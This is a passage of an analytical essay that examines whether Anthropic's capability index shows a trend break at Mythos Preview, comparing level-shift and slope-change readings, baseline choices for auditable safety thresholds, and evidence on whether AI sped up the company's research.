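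Those 5.8 points could be a temporary shock, a level shift or a slope change that began at Opus 4.6. An analyst can describe any of the three by adding one coefficient to the old line. In each case, the coefficient reduces Mythos Preview's residual to zero and leaves the other eight unchanged, so the sum of squares, F statistic, AIC and BIC are identical. The three explanations differ only in their forecasts, which are given below for a model released on 9 June 2026, the date of Anthropic's next frontier model.

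| Explanation | Distance above the old line | Change from Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary shock, fully faded | 0 | −3.5 |
| Level shift | 5.8 | +2.3 |
| Slope change | 11.8 | +8.3 |

Anthropic could not yet make this comparison in April, but it ran two other checks. In the first, it removed groups of benchmarks and models and refitted the lines. It describes the ratio as relatively stable when it did this, but concludes elsewhere in the same document that the size of the bend varied significantly in its stress tests. The finding that there was a bend seems to have been more robust than the estimate of its size.

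The second check refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. This is a sensible test, similar in spirit to Andrews's end-of-sample test, because it shows how large an ordinary surprise is. But it can't be very powerful here, because if a line needs at least three points, eight earlier models provide only five past surprises, so Mythos Preview's would be the largest of the six by chance one time in six. Anthropic did not publish a false-alarm rate for its version of the ratio, and Ho and colleagues' original rule raised false alarms 38% of the time in simulations.

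### The model that the ratio leaves out

Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above the old trend line, which is within the trend's error. It did not affect the slope ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview, and the frontier rule excludes any model that does not set a record.

Including Opus 4.7 would have made a large difference. If the earlier line stays fixed and the later line starts from it at Opus 4.6, the distances above give a ratio of 3.6 with Mythos Preview alone and 2.3 with Opus 4.7 added.

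The rule is defensible because the threshold concerns the most capable model, and a company that releases a cheaper model nine days later has not lost any ability. But the rule also excludes the evidence that would identify a temporary shock. If Anthropic's models had returned to the old trend line after April, they would have taken about five months to reach Mythos Preview's score. Until then, none of them would have set a record, and the ratio would have stayed at its April value.

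The frontier also moved from Opus models to Mythos models. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, suspects that size is a key part of the difference between them. If so, part of the April jump reflects a decision to build a larger model. Comparing Opus models only with each other removes most of that effect and shows no bend in April.

Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence of whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because Mythos Preview had less than two months to contribute to it. Anthropic's staff first had wide access to Mythos Preview on 24 February.

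### Whether the bend lasted

The next frontier model was Mythos 5, which Anthropic also released to the public, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives Mythos 5 an AECI of 161.3, 2.4 points above Mythos Preview. A level shift implied a gain of 2.3 points. A slope change implied a score of about 167, above Mythos 5's 95% interval, and a complete return to the old trend line implied about 155.5, below the interval.

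The near-perfect match for the level shift is partly luck, since the interval is 8 points wide. Anthropic also interpreted its chart as a level shift, with the trend since Claude 3 Opus continuing at the old rate but shifted up by the Mythos Preview jump.

In July, Claude Opus 5 became the first Opus model above the old line. Its score of 162.1 was nominally the highest yet, but Anthropic treated it as a non-frontier model because it was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. Anthropic had counted Mythos 5 as a frontier model, even though its lead over Mythos Preview was also well within the error bars. In September the company referred to Opus 5 as its previous frontier. The rule for which models count as frontier evidently leaves some room for judgement, which matters because a single point can change the ratio so much. Anthropic did not see a further change in slope in July, but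 called the evidence inconclusive.

The September refit gives the longest comparison on one scale. Anthropic puts Mythos 5 at 159.5, Opus 5 at 160.7 and the new Mythos 5.1, whose public version is Claude Fable 5.1, at 162.0. The 2.5-point gain from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 took about three months, a rate of roughly 9 to 11 points a year. That is slightly slower than the old trend, but the intervals are too wide to establish a slowdown. Anthropic concluded that the jump had been "a one-time event" that raised the trend line without permanently increasing the pace.

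Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, rates the model's research abilities as equal to or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1. The company's internal measures still did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace.

The slope ratio would have been slow to show this. Suppose Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were each 5.8 points above the old line, so that the growth rate never changed. A hinge with its join fixed at Opus 4.6 would give these ratios as each model comes out.

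| Frontier models after the break | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 3.6 |
| Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 | 2.5 |
| All three | About 1.9 |

A hinge fit represents a jump as faster growth, so in June it would still have shown growth at more than twice the old rate, even though capability was rising at the old rate on a higher line. Each new model's distance from the old line is more informative, because it stays constant after a level shift but grows after a slope change.

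### The period that sets the baseline

A company that judges its own trend also chooses the baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum threshold that outsiders can audit and apply to every frontier developer. For cyber and biological risks, the paper estimates expected harm. For automated research, it proposes measuring the rate of AI progress, because automated research could worsen many different risks. An evaluator would quantify progress, establish a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it.

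The second step works best if the baseline period is fixed in advance, because a baseline that keeps updating includes some of the acceleration it is meant to detect. Suppose the rate of progress rises by 25% every year, and an evaluator compares the latest year with the two years before it. The ratio is always about 1.4, so it never reaches a threshold of 2. If the evaluator instead keeps the original two years as the baseline, the ratio passes 2 in less than two more years and exceeds 4 after five.

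A sudden change becomes harder to see in a similar way. If the pace doubles once and the evaluator fits the baseline to all the data so far, the ratio of the current pace to the baseline starts at 2. Once half of the data comes from after the change, the baseline slope has risen by half of the increase, and the ratio has fallen to 1.3.

Anthropic uses both a fixed and a moving baseline. Its charts keep the line fitted before Mythos Preview, but in September it also reassured readers that Mythos 5.1 was on roughly the same trend as models since Mythos Preview. Moving the baseline would be a problem if jumps kept coming. One 5.8-point jump each year on top of the old slope would raise average growth from 13.6 to 19.4 points a year, or 1.4 times the old pace. A jump every six months would raise it to 1.9 times. An evaluator who treated each jump as a one-time event and restarted from the higher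 line would never report an acceleration.

The result depends on which baseline period is fixed. In Epoch AI's public index, the pace since April 2024 is 1.9 times the earlier pace, so a baseline from 2022 and 2023 would already put the industry close to a threshold of 2, while one starting in mid-2024 would show no acceleration. Using the earlier baseline would hold developers responsible for a change that the arrival of reasoning models may explain, and it would rely on the noisiest scores in the series.

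Scores also have to be on the same scale to be comparable. Between the June and September reports, refitting lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points, three quarters of its June lead over Mythos Preview. An auditor would need to rescore the baseline models in every refit and compare only slopes from the same refit. For AECI, an outside auditor would also need access to Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

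### What could have caused the bend

Even a well-established break would not show whether the second half of Anthropic's threshold had been met. In April the company gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace of progress.

Its most direct evidence came from interviews in which staff who had worked on the advances behind Mythos Preview said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. This evidence addresses the cause of the trend break, but people may find it hard to judge how much a tool contributed to an idea. Anthropic also kept the details private because the research is sensitive, though it gave external reviewers more information.

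Anthropic also pointed out that the trend reflects past work. A jump at Mythos Preview would come from the research that produced that model, so any AI contribution would have come from earlier models. This is correct, but it limits the test as much as it supports the conclusion, because the company has to decide whether a model crosses the threshold before that model's effect on research can appear in its successors' scores.

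The argument from productivity depends on a number that nobody knows well. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic replied that progress also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, and that doubling the overall pace would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. If progress rises as a fixed power of researcher output, doubling it with a 40-fold uplift implies a power of

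ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or 1.3. With a power of 0.5, the same uplift would be enough to double it. The survey figure is also soft. In comments that Anthropic published in September, METR suspected that staff had overestimated their gains.

Anthropic followed up on early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias, since it investigated the positive claims but did not search for contributions that people had missed.

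These reasons make it unlikely that AI caused most of the April jump, but they don't show that AI contributed little to progress overall. By September, Anthropic believed that its use of recent models had been a key factor in *maintaining* its rate of progress. If research gets harder as the easier ideas run out, growing help from AI could keep progress on trend when it would otherwise have slowed. A break test would find no break in that case, because it compares progress with the past and not with what would have happened without AI. The company also warned that very recent acceleration would be hard to detect with its indicators.

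METR now treats past and future acceleration as separate questions. In its evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the model's development, and whether using the model would do so now. A capability trend is mainly evidence about the first question. The second requires evidence about research work itself, where progress can differ from the general index, as the break in research skill reported by Jaffe and Sherburn suggests. METR's September findings on Mythos 5.1 also varied by task. The model did markedly better than earlier public models in a contest to train a small language model quickly, which METR considered consistent with an above-trend gain in some research skills, but it was still below expert level on tasks that called for more judgement and open-ended reasoning.
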